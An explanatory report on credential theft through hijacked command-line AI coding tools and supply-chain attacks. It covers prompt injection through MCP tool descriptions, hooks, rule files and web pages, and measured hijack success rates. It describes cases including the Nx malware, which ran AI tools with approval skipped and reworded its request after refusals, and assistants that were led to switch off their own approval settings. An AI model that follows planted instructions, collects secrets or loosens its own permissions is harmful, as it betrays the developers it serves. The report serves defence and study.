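# Credential theft through hijacked command-line AI tools, and its spread through software supply chains

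## Command-line AI tools, developer credentials and package registries

A command-line AI tool is a program, run from a terminal or a code editor, in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code for the user. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Developers run these tools on the machines that hold their credentials. A credential is any secret that proves identity to a system, such as a password, an access token, an API key (a string that a program presents to an online service) or an SSH key (a file that lets its holder log in to remote machines).

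Some of those credentials can also give attackers access to other people's machines. Developers rarely write a program from scratch. They install shared code, called packages, from public stores called package registries. The best known are npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Anyone with the right credential can publish a new version of a package, and everyone who installs that version runs its code. In August 2025, attackers did this to the build tool Nx. Their releases searched users' machines for sensitive data and tried to use the AI tools they found there. Strumpflohner describes the attack in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account.

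### One session at the command line

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a project's folder, starts Claude Code and types "fix the failing tests". The model produces only text, so it acts on the machine by requesting tools, for example to read a file or run a command. The program around the model gets the user's approval if the action needs it, carries out the action and passes the output back to the model. Once the model has the tests' error messages, it might request a search for the relevant source file, then an edit, then another test run. Anthropic describes this as a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying the result, and a single request can set off dozens of actions.

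The tool does all of this under the developer's own account, so by default the operating system gives its commands the same permissions as the developer's. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) point out in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that on a personal laptop, the agent can also reach and use the user's secrets and login credentials. This access is part of normal operation, since the tool relies on the same permissions to run the tests.

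Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the old version. This covers only files, and Anthropic notes that actions on remote systems cannot be undone this way. Restoring a file also cannot retrieve a key that has already left the machine.

### Approval prompts and permission modes

An approval prompt is a request for the user's permission before the program takes an action, such as running a command. The permission mode determines which actions require approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or access the network. It does not require approval to read files in the project folder.

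Vyskočil and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step approval works as long as the user checks each command, but they expect most developers to eventually give in and "allow all". They don't measure this, but it is plausible because a session with dozens of actions requires dozens of approvals, and nearly all of the actions should be approved. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists reduced "prompt fatigue" as one reason to use auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user.

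Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode unless a setting specifies otherwise, so a person typically no longer approves each command. In earlier versions, auto mode was the default only on some subscription plans.

The classifier reviews only some of the tool's actions. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written to allow or forbid particular commands. It then allows most reads, and most edits inside the project folder, without review, though the first read outside that folder prompts the user. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks commands that send sensitive data to outside addresses or print a live credential into the session's record. It allows the tool to read a project's ".env" file, a text file where many projects keep passwords and keys, to send a credential to the service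 it belongs to, and to install packages that the project already lists. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

The main reason for that caution is prompt injection, in which a language model reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if the user had given them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, trace the weakness to how these tools supply input to their models. The developer's request, the project's files and text from the web all enter the model as one stream, with no structural boundary between instructions and content to read. Anthropic's design partly accounts for this. When Claude Code itself sends an action to the classifier, instead of leaving the review to Anthropic's servers, it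 removes the contents of files and web pages so that text planted there cannot reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier still receives the project's standing instruction file, which may come from someone else.

Claude Code also has a bypass mode, which runs almost every action without review by a person or a classifier. It still asks for confirmation in a few cases, such as before a command that would delete the user's home folder. Anthropic recommends this mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access, and states that the mode offers no protection against prompt injection.

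OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* in June 2026, commands by default have no network access and can write only inside the working folder. Codex runs commands within those limits without a prompt and asks the user when a command needs to go beyond them. Users can let a reviewer model make that decision instead, or choose a full-access mode that removes both the sandbox and the prompts. Claude Code's auto mode has to judge whether a command that would send out a key looks legitimate, whereas Codex's defaults deny that command the network access it needs. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, as a separate setting that users can combine with auto mode.

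### Settings files, hooks and MCP servers

These tools keep their permission rules and other preferences in plain-text settings files. A file in the user's home folder applies to all of that user's projects. A project can also contain its own settings file, which is then included in the repository, the store of a project's files and their history that developers share through services such as GitHub. An organisation can impose a further file on all its staff. The project's file poses a particular risk because a developer who downloads a stranger's repository also downloads the stranger's settings. Anthropic has blocked the most direct abuse by preventing a project's settings from switching on auto mode or bypass mode.

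A hook is a command that an AI tool or editor runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session, without the model choosing to run it. Developers use hooks for tasks such as checking a file's format after each edit, and security teams use them to block dangerous commands. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, these hooks run with the user's full permissions and can modify, delete or access any file that the user's account can.

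In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run any hooks from settings files until the user has answered a single question confirming that they trust the whole folder. Scripts and other automated jobs often start the tool with nobody present to answer. In those runs, Claude Code treats the folder as trusted and runs the repository's hooks, even if no one has ever approved the folder. Anthropic advises users to review the settings files in a stranger's repository before running automated jobs on it.

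Users can also extend the tool with MCP servers, which are programs that give an AI assistant extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. A server might let the assistant search a company's bug reports or query a database. According to Anthropic, a server can run remotely or on the user's own machine, and a configuration file records which servers a user has added. A team can share that file with the project, just like the settings. A server that fetches outside content can also expose the session to prompt injection, so Anthropic tells users to verify that they trust each server before connecting it.

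### What each credential opens

Developers accumulate many secrets. Some belong to the developer, some to the project and some to the build pipeline (also called continuous integration, or CI), which automatically tests, builds and releases software.

| Credential | Where it usually sits | What it opens |
| :- | :- | :- |
| SSH key | Developer's machine | Remote servers, and code repositories that accept the key |
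| GitHub token | Developer's machine; build pipeline | Reading or changing repositories, within the rights attached to the token |
| Cloud key | Developer's machine; build pipeline | Servers, databases and stored files, within the owner's rights |
| Publishing credential | Maintainer's machine; build pipeline | New releases of a package |
| AI service key | Developer's machine | Use of a language model at the owner's expense |
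| Application secrets | ".env" files in the project folder | The databases and outside services that the application uses |

The publishing credential needs a separate term because its theft can harm strangers who install the package. Nx had about six million installs a week when the attackers used its publishing token.

Secrets also get saved by accident. Claude Code writes every message, command and result of a session to a plain-text file on the user's machine, so a key that a command printed once can still be there weeks later. The tool needs its own credential to reach the model, and Vyskočil and colleagues point out that this key should be hidden from the tool even though the tool has to use it.

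Build pipelines hold fewer kinds of secrets, but those secrets often give more access. A pipeline that releases a package needs a way to publish it, and on GitHub each pipeline run also receives a token for the repository. What that token can do depends on a setting that many maintainers have never checked. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but did not change existing ones, Strumpflohner notes. The Nx repository still had the old default, which let every pipeline run change the repository's contents.

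The risk from a stolen credential also depends on how long it works. A long-lived token works until someone revokes it or it reaches a distant expiry date, usually from any machine, so a thief can copy it today and use it next month. A short-lived token often expires within minutes or hours and is usually issued for one particular job. This gives a thief less time, but malicious code already running inside the job can use the token immediately, and may use it to obtain a more valuable one. The Nx attackers used a pipeline's own GitHub token to obtain the npm token that the project had stored.

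Exfiltration is the transfer of stolen data out of the victim's systems. It is a separate step from finding the data, so a defender who misses one may still catch the other.

### One package, from maintainer to user

For example, the maintainer of a small library that reads dates might keep its code on GitHub. After fixing a bug, she marks the new version, and the build pipeline runs the tests, assembles the package and uploads it to the npm registry with a publishing credential. The registry checks that the credential is valid for that package, but no human reviewer has to approve the code before other people can install it.

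A developer installs the packages a project needs with a package manager, the program that fetches them. The project may list the date library by name, or another package it uses may depend on the library. Many projects accept any compatible newer version, so they can receive a new release without anyone choosing it. A lock file, which records the exact versions in use, prevents this until somebody updates the file.

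An install script is code in a package that runs automatically when the package is installed. Legitimate packages use install scripts for tasks such as compiling a component for the user's machine. Package managers differ in whether they run these scripts without asking. If they do, the script runs under the account of whoever started the installation, with the same access as the AI tool described above. A developer can therefore run some of a package's code without ever calling the library or opening its source.

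Build pipelines also install packages, and an install script that runs in one may have access to a credential for publishing a different package. This makes supply-chain worms possible. A supply-chain worm is malicious code that uses credentials stolen from one victim to infect packages or repositories that reach the next.

### Trusted publishing and provenance

Trusted publishing lets maintainers release packages without keeping a long-lived publishing token in a settings page or on a laptop, where someone could copy it. The maintainer tells the registry once which repository and pipeline may release the package. When that pipeline runs, its hosting service uses the OpenID Connect standard to issue a signed statement of the pipeline's identity. The registry checks this statement against the maintainer's entry and, if they match, issues a short-lived publishing credential for that release.

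The Nx team moved to trusted publishing after the attack and now also requires a person to confirm each release with a second factor. They added this manual step because, as Strumpflohner writes, anyone who gained access to the Nx repository before the attack could publish to npm. Trusted publishing alone does not change that. It removes the secret that a thief could steal, but the repository and its pipeline still need guarding.

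A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and by which pipeline a package was built. It proves the package's origin but not that the code is harmless. If an attacker uses a stolen GitHub token to add a malicious change to the date library's repository, and the maintainer's pipeline builds and releases it, the attestation will be genuine because that pipeline did build the package from that repository.

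Attestations are more useful against someone who has stolen a publishing token and uploads from elsewhere. The malicious Nx releases had no attestation, so the team could tell that they had not come from its pipeline. This did not protect the people who installed them, because npm installed packages without attestations like any others. A missing attestation is suspicious only if the package's earlier releases had one, and someone has to check for it. Nx has since built such a check into parts of its own software.

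### What counts as a hijacked tool

A hijacked tool is a command-line AI tool that carries out an attacker's instructions. The attacker may have altered the tool's program, its settings, or only a file that it later reads. Liu and colleagues use "hijack" for tampering with the input, where hidden instructions make the assistant run an attacker's commands with the developer's privileges. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions without any attacker involved is not hijacked, even if it causes harm. Vyskočil and colleagues likewise list that risk separately from prompt injection.

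When an attacker has tampered only with the input, the program on disk is the vendor's genuine release, and it runs under the right account. A scanner that compares files with a list of known malware may find nothing to match, so detection has to rely on the tool's actions. Behavioural monitoring means recording and judging what programs and accounts do on machines, in pipelines, on networks and in registries. A behavioural signature is a pattern of actions, rather than a known file or address, that indicates a compromise. Such a pattern can be hard to recognise in a coding tool, which routinely reads configuration files, runs shell commands, installs packages and contacts outside services. Vyskočil and colleagues remark of general-purpose AI agents that a loyal servant and a backdoor are technically the same thing and differ only in the assumed intentions.

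## How an attacker takes control of a command-line AI tool

An attacker can hijack a command-line AI tool by altering its program, its settings or the text its model reads. Malware already running on a machine can also run the unmodified tool with its own prompt, as the malicious Nx releases did. These methods require different kinds of access and leave different traces.

| What the attacker alters | Access the attacker needs first | What the attacker gains | What a defender can find later |
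| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Program | Control of a place that distributes it, or a user who installs a look-alike | Code that runs when the program loads, whatever the model does | Files that differ from the vendor's release, and anything the code installed |
| Settings | Code running on the machine, or the ability to change a repository that the user opens | Commands or extra tools that come back in every session | Unfamiliar hooks or MCP servers in settings files |
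| Input | A way to put text where the model will read it | Actions under the user's account, usually for one session | The planted text, if it is still there, and the session record |
| Nothing | Code running on the machine | A model's help in searching the machine | A record of the tool starting, and the session record |

Real attacks often combine these routes. In a campaign from February 2026, a look-alike package ran on the developer's machine, changed the settings of the AI tools it found, and used those settings to feed hidden instructions to the model. Distinguishing the routes still helps, because each change needs its own clean-up. For instance, deleting the package does not restore the settings.

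### The altered Claude Code extension

Cursor is an AI code editor that can load extensions, which are add-ons that run inside it. Anthropic makes an extension that brings Claude Code into the editor, and Cursor distributes it through its own marketplace. On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of this extension there. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, they were available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, roughly 11 hours, and affected at most 5,000 users. Cursor's figure is an upper limit on how many people received the altered extension. It does not measure how many machines the attacker later entered.

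TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reported, after Cursor had published its findings, that the attackers had compromised neither Anthropic's genuine extension nor Open VSX, an open marketplace that several other editors use. Some early reports had placed the altered copy on Open VSX, which would have put those editors' users at risk. Phorion, the macOS security company that found the backdoor, corrected this in its own post on 30 October, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (anoni.net community, 2026).

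The attack began when Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other firms, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker used the key to copy data from a storage area that the two companies shared. The data included records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some of these records contained credentials in readable form. Cursor says this affected fewer than 0.01% of its customers, but the attacker used the credentials to get into several online services that Cursor uses internally.

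The attacker found more credentials there. TecnoAndroid reported that Cursor noticed the unusual activity, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials, but by then the attacker also had a credential that could publish extensions. A key that appeared once had stayed on record, as happens with Claude Code's session files, but on a server the developers did not control.

For some weeks it was unclear how the altered copy appeared under Anthropic's name. Phorion's chief technology officer told *Ars Technica* that it came from Anthropic's official marketplace account. Rojas (2026) reported in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that Cursor later gave a different explanation: the attacker had placed the copies directly on the cache, the store of ready-made files from which the marketplace serves downloads. On that account, the attacker did not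 need to control anything at Anthropic. Users could not have noticed the difference, since the publisher's name was correct. Many also got the new version without choosing to install it, because Cursor updates extensions automatically by default.

### What the extension did

Hall (2026) analysed the altered copy for Phorion in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*. The attacker had added code at the start of the extension's main file and left the rest looking normal. The editor ran this code as soon as it loaded the file, so the user did not have to open Claude Code or click on anything.

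The code added the attacker's SSH key to the list of keys that can log in to the user's account. It then tried to turn on the computer's SSH service, which accepts such logins. It also opened an outgoing connection to the attacker's server, which the attacker could use to get back into the machine. Background scripts retried the connection about once a minute and restarted after a reboot.

The code also sent the attacker a description of the machine, including the user's name, the public internet address and the email address in the user's Git settings. It added the names of up to 40 environment variables that appeared to hold keys, tokens or passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*. Environment variables are named values that programs receive when they start, and developers often keep keys in them. The code did not send the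 values. Hall noted that the attacker could use the names alone to identify which machines held cloud credentials and were worth attacking first.

On most machines the attacker could not have logged in, because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. Hall also found a mistake in the Mac code, which checked whether remote login was off. macOS blocks ordinary users from checking this, and the code continued as if remote login were on. The backdoor was ready to use on Macs whose owners had already turned on remote login. Cursor later worked with the hosting provider to take the attacker's server offline, which disabled the connection on every machine.

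The attacker's code ran inside the editor, with the permissions of the editor and its user, and did not involve the language model. Approval prompts and auto mode's classifier govern only the actions that a model requests, so a cautious permission mode would have made no difference. The attacker benefited from Claude Code's distribution, because many developers have the extension and their editors update it automatically.

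For the same reason, the attack leaves the traces of ordinary malware, such as a new SSH key and new programs that start with the computer. These remain after the user uninstalls the extension or updates to the next version. Cursor advised users to search their list of permitted SSH keys for "svc-telemetry", the label on the attacker's key. Hall recommended also comparing the key's fingerprint (a short code computed from the key), because the label is only a comment. Phorion suggested checking the SSH logs for logins with that key that appear to come from the machine itself, to find out whether anyone had used it. Cursor also told affected users to replace every credential that the machine could reach, using a different, trusted system.

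### Packages that imitate AI tools

An attacker without access to a distributor can use typosquatting, which means publishing a package under a name similar to the real one and waiting for users to install it by mistake. MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the security company Safety found an npm package that posed as Claude Code.

A larger campaign in February 2026 used the same trick. Socket, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, found at least 19 of them on npm under two publisher names and called the campaign SANDWORM_MODE. The Hacker News lists the packages, which include "claud-code", "cloude-code" and "opencraw", an imitation of the popular AI agent OpenClaw. Others imitated ordinary libraries, such as one that checks whether a terminal can display colours. The imitations still worked like the libraries they copied,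 so a developer who installed one by mistake might not notice.

Socket also found four packages from the same campaign that contained no malicious code, which it called sleepers. An attacker could add harmful code in a later release, after people have come to depend on the package, so a clean scan of the current version would not show that later versions are safe.

The malicious packages worked in two stages. The first ran when a program loaded the package, collecting credentials and sending out any cryptocurrency wallet keys within seconds. The second searched more thoroughly, tried to spread to other packages and repositories, and changed the settings of AI tools. On a developer's machine, the second stage first waited 48 hours plus a random period of up to 48 more. According to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack*, it skipped this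 delay when it ran in a build pipeline.

The difference makes sense for the attacker. A pipeline run may last only a few minutes, so code that waits two days would never run. On a laptop, the delay separates the installation from its most visible effects, so someone who tries out a new package for an afternoon would see only the first stage. An investigator who finds changed settings should therefore look at packages installed up to four days earlier, and perhaps longer if the machine was switched off during that time.

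### A planted MCP server

SANDWORM_MODE is most unusual for how its second stage changed AI tools. The malware installed an MCP server on the victim's machine and added it to the configuration files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue (an assistant for VS Code) if it found them.

An MCP server gives the assistant a list of its tools with written descriptions, which the model reads to decide which tool to use. The planted server offered three tools that looked harmless. According to The Hacker News, each contained hidden instructions for the assistant to read the user's SSH keys, the file where Amazon's cloud tools store credentials, npm's settings file (which can hold a publishing credential) and ".env" files. The assistant was to copy what it found into a folder on the same machine, where the attacker could collect it later.

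Help Net Security instead reports that, in the last step, the instructions prompt the assistant to send the contents out. The difference matters for detection because if the assistant only copies files into a local folder, a defender watching the AI tool's outgoing traffic would see nothing unusual, and the folder would be the better clue.

The malware already ran under the user's account, so it could read the same files without the assistant, and its own searches did so. The attacker most likely involved the assistant because the planted server remains in the configuration after the developer removes the package. An assistant that follows the server's instructions a month later could collect keys created after the malware ran. The reads would also come from a program that routinely opens configuration files, so they might draw less attention.

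However, the attack works only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Neither outlet's report on Socket's findings gives the number of infected machines or describes a case in which an assistant carried out the instructions. Claude Code's current auto mode should also interrupt part of the attack, because it asks the user before the first read outside the project folder, and SSH keys and cloud credentials are normally stored outside that folder. It would not ask before reading a ".env" file inside the project.

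SANDWORM_MODE also used a method that needs no model. Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code, has its own hooks, which run at set moments, such as when a developer saves a change to the project's history. The malware installed a hook that could run or download the malware again whenever the developer worked on the code. Socket therefore advised victims to check Git's hook folders and templates as well as the lists of MCP servers in their AI tools.

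Npm has removed the packages, and GitHub and Cloudflare have shut down the accounts and services that received the stolen data. Some of the malware's functions were still switched off when Socket found it, including one that would delete the user's home folder if the malware lost its access to GitHub and npm. Socket took this as a sign that the attackers were still developing the malware.

### Start-up hooks

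An attacker can regain access more reliably through an AI tool's hooks than through a planted MCP server, which works only if the model follows hidden instructions. The tool runs hooks without involving the model, so an attacker who can add one line to the right settings file can run code in every session.

The Mini Shai-Hulud wave of May 2026 used hooks in this way. A group called TeamPCP infected packages from TanStack, Mistral AI and other projects, and the malware used stolen credentials to spread further. It collected credentials on each machine and could also leave hooks in Claude Code and VS Code that ran the credential stealer again at every launch, according to The Hacker News. The hooks let the malware survive a reboot without the infected package having to run again.

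If a developer removes the package and creates new keys but overlooks the hook, the next session can send the new keys to the attacker, so the settings need cleaning before the keys are replaced. Mini Shai-Hulud also checked every minute whether a certain token still worked, and deleted the user's home folder if the developer had revoked it. The Hacker News therefore advised victims to isolate the machine and copy its entire disk before revoking anything.

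In the testmetest campaign, found in October 2026, the attackers put hooks into repositories. The campaign started with npm packages, some of which ran code during installation without declaring an install script. Guy Korolevski and Yair Benamou of the security company JFrog then found the attackers' files in 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners. IlSoftware.it reports that the affected repositories included settings for Claude Code, Google's Gemini, Cursor and VS Code. In Claude Code, a hook ran a malicious script from the same repository when a session started.

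A malicious hook in a repository can affect people who never installed a malicious package. They only have to download the project and open it in one of these tools, provided the tool allows the hook to run. In an interactive session, Claude Code first asks whether the user trusts the folder, but a developer who has just downloaded a familiar project from its usual owner has little reason to say no. Automated jobs, as described earlier, skip the question.

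The script was hard to find. It was about 12.9 to 13.7 megabytes, very large for a text file of program code, and GitHub's search did not index it. JFrog's first search found traces in 26 repositories, where the main files appeared to be empty. The researchers found the actual contents only when they retrieved the stored files directly. They then checked the same owners' other repositories, which brought the total to 42. They also found ten versions of the file that looked different but unpacked to the same malicious program.

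These difficulties affected the first estimates of the campaign's size. SafeDep, another security company, had identified 18 packages published between 19 and 25 October and believed the campaign was confined to accounts the attackers controlled. JFrog extended the list to 25 package names, some with harmless releases that served as cover, and traced activity in genuine repositories back to July. A repository owner who searched GitHub for the script during those months and found nothing would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The hook itself is easier to spot because it has to be in a settings file that the tool can read, and any change to that file appears in the project's history.

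### When a tool acts before the user agrees

Asking the user to trust a folder helps only if the tool waits for the answer before acting on the folder's settings. *CVE-2025-64109* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in the test version of Cursor's command-line tool, which did not wait. A CVE number identifies a publicly known security flaw. If a repository's configuration listed an MCP server, the tool started that server without warning as soon as the user opened the project. Starting a server means running a command, so the repository's author could run code on the user's machine. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and Cursor fixed it in a September 2025 release.

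Liu and colleagues list similar flaws in other products, including Claude Code, Codex and the editor Zed. In Claude Code, a tampered configuration file in a project could run code before the developer was asked whether to trust the project. The user's only mistake in such a case is opening the project, and the only remedies are to install a fixed version of the tool or to open unfamiliar code in an isolated environment.

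Another flaw on their list allowed text in the model's input to change the tool's settings. Hidden instructions in a project's source files could make GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, change the editor's settings so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. An attacker needed only text in a file to get the assistant to run commands without asking.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

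The weakness arises because the model receives the developer's request in the same stream of input as project files, command output and MCP tool descriptions. Many other kinds of software avoid this mixture. For example, a program can send a command and the user's data to a database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Current language models have no separate channel for data, which is why Liu and colleagues call the problem architectural.

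Developers of AI tools can label parts of the model's input, for example by marking a passage as the contents of a file, and train the model to give such passages less authority. However, the model still has to interpret the label along with everything else, and training makes it less likely to obey planted text but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Liu and colleagues consider filters that look for suspicious instructions fragile for the same reason. Their tests used fairly plain wording, and they expect real attackers to disguise their instructions better.

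A coding tool also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in files, because it needs to follow some of them, such as a project's standing instructions for the tool or its steps for building the software. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and whether the user would agree to it, and often neither is clear from the text. An attacker can word a planted instruction like any other project requirement, so the attack is hard to filter out even for a model that understands the text perfectly.

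A successful prompt injection is more serious in a command-line AI tool than in a chatbot, where it produces only a bad answer that the user can read and reject.

### How often such attacks succeed

Liu and colleagues used a test system called AIShellJack to measure how often hidden instructions can hijack an AI coding assistant. They wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 known attack techniques and hid them in rule files, which tell an assistant how to work on a project. They then gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot ordinary programming tasks in five real codebases and recorded which commands the assistants ran. The attacks succeeded in 41% to 84% of cases. Success rates differed little between programming languages or between models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

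These percentages are for products and models from 2025, and vendors have since released newer ones. Assistants are also meant to obey rule files, so an instruction there is more likely to work than the same sentence in, say, an error message. The study is better evidence that different products share the weakness than of today's success rate.

More recent results suggest that the problem persists. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts when it was asked to summarise a web page. It also reports that Anthropic told him the tool was working as designed. Rehberger had refined the attack before measuring its success rate, so the figure is not the chance that an ordinary web page will take over a session.

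AIShellJack reports that when a planted instruction told an assistant to find cloud credentials, the assistant first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder because the wider search was inefficient. A general instruction was enough, whereas conventional malware needs a script that anticipates each machine. The order and wording of the commands can therefore vary from one victim to the next, so a defender who looks for one exact command may miss the others.

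Taking away an assistant's ability to run terminal commands did not stop every attack, because the assistant could still write the harmful action into the project's source code. The developer would then run it during normal testing, when the AI tool's limits no longer applied.

### Where planted instructions turn up

An attacker can put such text in many places, so this route has the lowest entry requirements. Liu and colleagues cite flaws in which the instructions arrived in a file's name, in an unread message on the chat service Slack, and on a web page that the assistant visited. Developers also import instructions deliberately, for example by adding skills, which are shared files that teach an assistant how to do a task. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill in the public collections that the security company Snyk examined.

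Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from these collections in early 2026 and reported critical security problems in 13.4% of them. That figure includes badly written skills as well as malicious ones. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware, so, like SANDWORM_MODE, they did not rely on the model alone.

In a case from October 2026, Forever Security, a company that sells protection for developers' machines, found an instruction file for coding agents in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering guidelines. According to the anoni.net community, it contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to change its settings for the whole machine, connect to an MCP server chosen by the attacker and install a malicious npm package. Forever says its product stopped the package before installation, and npm has since removed it.

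If the file had worked as intended, input from a single session would have altered settings that also applied to the user's other projects, and the change would have lasted even after someone deleted the file. An investigator might therefore find the altered settings but not the text that started the attack, which may have been deleted or may have been on a web page that has since changed. The tool's session record can fill some of the gap, since it shows what the model read and which commands it ran. But the record is an ordinary file under the user's account, so a hijacked tool with the same permissions could alter it too.

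Forever then reproduced the attack in an isolated environment, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious one. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, though they had not seen one used in a real attack. In about half of those tests, Claude Code changed its settings as instructed and connected to the researchers' server, exposing the user's login token. These are a vendor's tests of its own discovery, and the account includes no independent replication.

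Forever does not believe that OpenAI or Anthropic has anything to patch. Agents are designed to follow instruction files in folders that the user trusts, and websites have long been able to place files in the Downloads folder without permission. The researchers did not know how this file got there. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked in it. Developers can avoid this version of the attack by moving a downloaded project to its own folder before they start the agent.

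## Malware that asked AI tools to find secrets: the Nx compromise of August 2025

The malware in the malicious Nx releases started the AI tools it found on each machine and asked them to look for files worth stealing. The attackers did not alter the tools themselves. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) calls this one of the first documented supply chain attacks to use AI tools in this way. The case is often called "s1ngularity", after the name the malware gave to the public repositories where it uploaded its results. Those results included the AI tools' replies, so security companies could count how often the method worked.

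### An unsafe check in the build pipeline

On 21 August 2025, the Nx team added an automated check for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Almost anyone can submit one to a public project. The check printed each request's title so that the team could enforce a standard format. It inserted the title directly into a shell command, so an attacker could run a command by writing it in the title. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) repeats an estimate that Claude Code had generated the flawed code, but gives no basis for it.

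The check ran with the repository's own permissions even when the request came from a stranger, and the old GitHub default described earlier let it change the repository. Strumpflohner adds that the team had made it possible to start the publishing pipeline by hand, which also let any program with a suitable token start it.

About six hours after the team added the check, someone pointed out the flaw on X. The team saw the post the next day and removed the check from the main branch within half an hour. According to OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), a database entry that reproduces the team's own advisory, the team did not see how the flaw could expose secrets, because the check had no access to them, and believed that removing the check had solved the problem. But GitHub runs such a check from whichever branch (a parallel copy of the code) the pull request targets, and some outdated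 branches still contained it.

According to the team's reconstruction, the attacker targeted one of those branches on 24 August. The command in the title obtained a GitHub token with write access to the repository, and the attacker used it to start the publishing pipeline with an altered script. Nx had protected its main branch against unauthorised changes, but the attacker could run the script from outside that branch. The script sent the npm token to an outside address, and the attacker then deleted the branches and the records of the runs. All of this took about 20 minutes. These runs published nothing, so users saw no change, and the team discovered the theft only after the malicious releases appeared.

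### Four hours of malicious releases

Nx maintainers needed a second factor to log in to npm but not to publish, so the attacker could publish with only the stolen token. The first malicious release appeared at 10:32 pm UTC on 26 August. Over about the next two hours, the attacker published eight versions of the main package and infected releases of seven related packages.

A user posted a warning on the project's GitHub page at 12:30 am, but no team member noticed it for almost an hour and a half, and the attacker published two more versions in that time. Npm removed the infected versions of the main package at 2:44 am, just over four hours after the first release. Snyk gives a longer figure of about five hours and 20 minutes, which matches the time until the Nx team revoked the compromised account's access. Two related packages, with far fewer releases on the list, stayed available for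 almost 12 hours.

Some victims had never chosen to install Nx and had no project that used it. When VS Code started, the Nx team's extension for the editor, Nx Console, fetched the newest version of the main package just to check its version number. This ran the malicious install script. In its first report, Wiz, a cloud security company, also found cases where the malware ran in build pipelines.

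The script stopped immediately on Windows. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked secrets, found that 85% of the infected systems ran macOS, perhaps only because Nx users tend to prefer it.

### What the script took and what it asked AI tools to find

The malware collected data in two ways. Ordinary code, without using any AI tool, gathered the secrets whose location the attacker knew in advance. It got the user's token from GitHub's command-line program and copied npm's settings file and all environment variables.

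The script also checked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found any of them, it started them in modes that skip approval prompts and asked them to search the disk and write a list of file locations. Ordinary code then read the list and copied the contents of every file on it, so the tools did not have to open the files or send them anywhere.

*Popular Nx Build System Package Compromised with Data-Stealing Malware* (Kurmi, 2025) and several other early reports list SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets among the script's targets. The published code has no separate step for collecting key files or wallets, so it could reach them only if an AI tool put them on the list. A private key stored in an environment variable would be an exception.

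The script then used the GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded everything there. If it found no token, the upload failed and the data stayed on the machine. The figures below therefore cover only developers who had GitHub's command-line program installed and were logged in. These developers may also be more likely than others to have an AI tool. Nobody knows how many people were infected without leaking anything.

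The script also added a shutdown command to the files that run when a user opens a terminal. On many machines this only produced a password prompt. It was an odd choice for a credential thief, since an unexpected prompt could alert the victim.

Google calls this malware QUIETVAULT. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists it with four other malware families that contain AI functions or instructions aimed at AI systems. Google had seen QUIETVAULT and two of the others in real operations, and considered the remaining two experimental.

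### Three versions of the request

The attacker used at least three versions of the request to the AI tools in about two hours. The first named places to search and focused on cryptocurrency wallets and files that often hold secrets. The second claimed that the tool was part of an authorised security test and asked for a much wider range of text files. The third dropped this claim and described an ordinary file search that emphasised configuration files. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the mention of security testing led to refusals.

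A plausible explanation is that the claim drew attention to the purpose of the search. Coding tools routinely list configuration files, but a request to search a whole machine as part of a security test resembles the misuse that model developers train their models to refuse.

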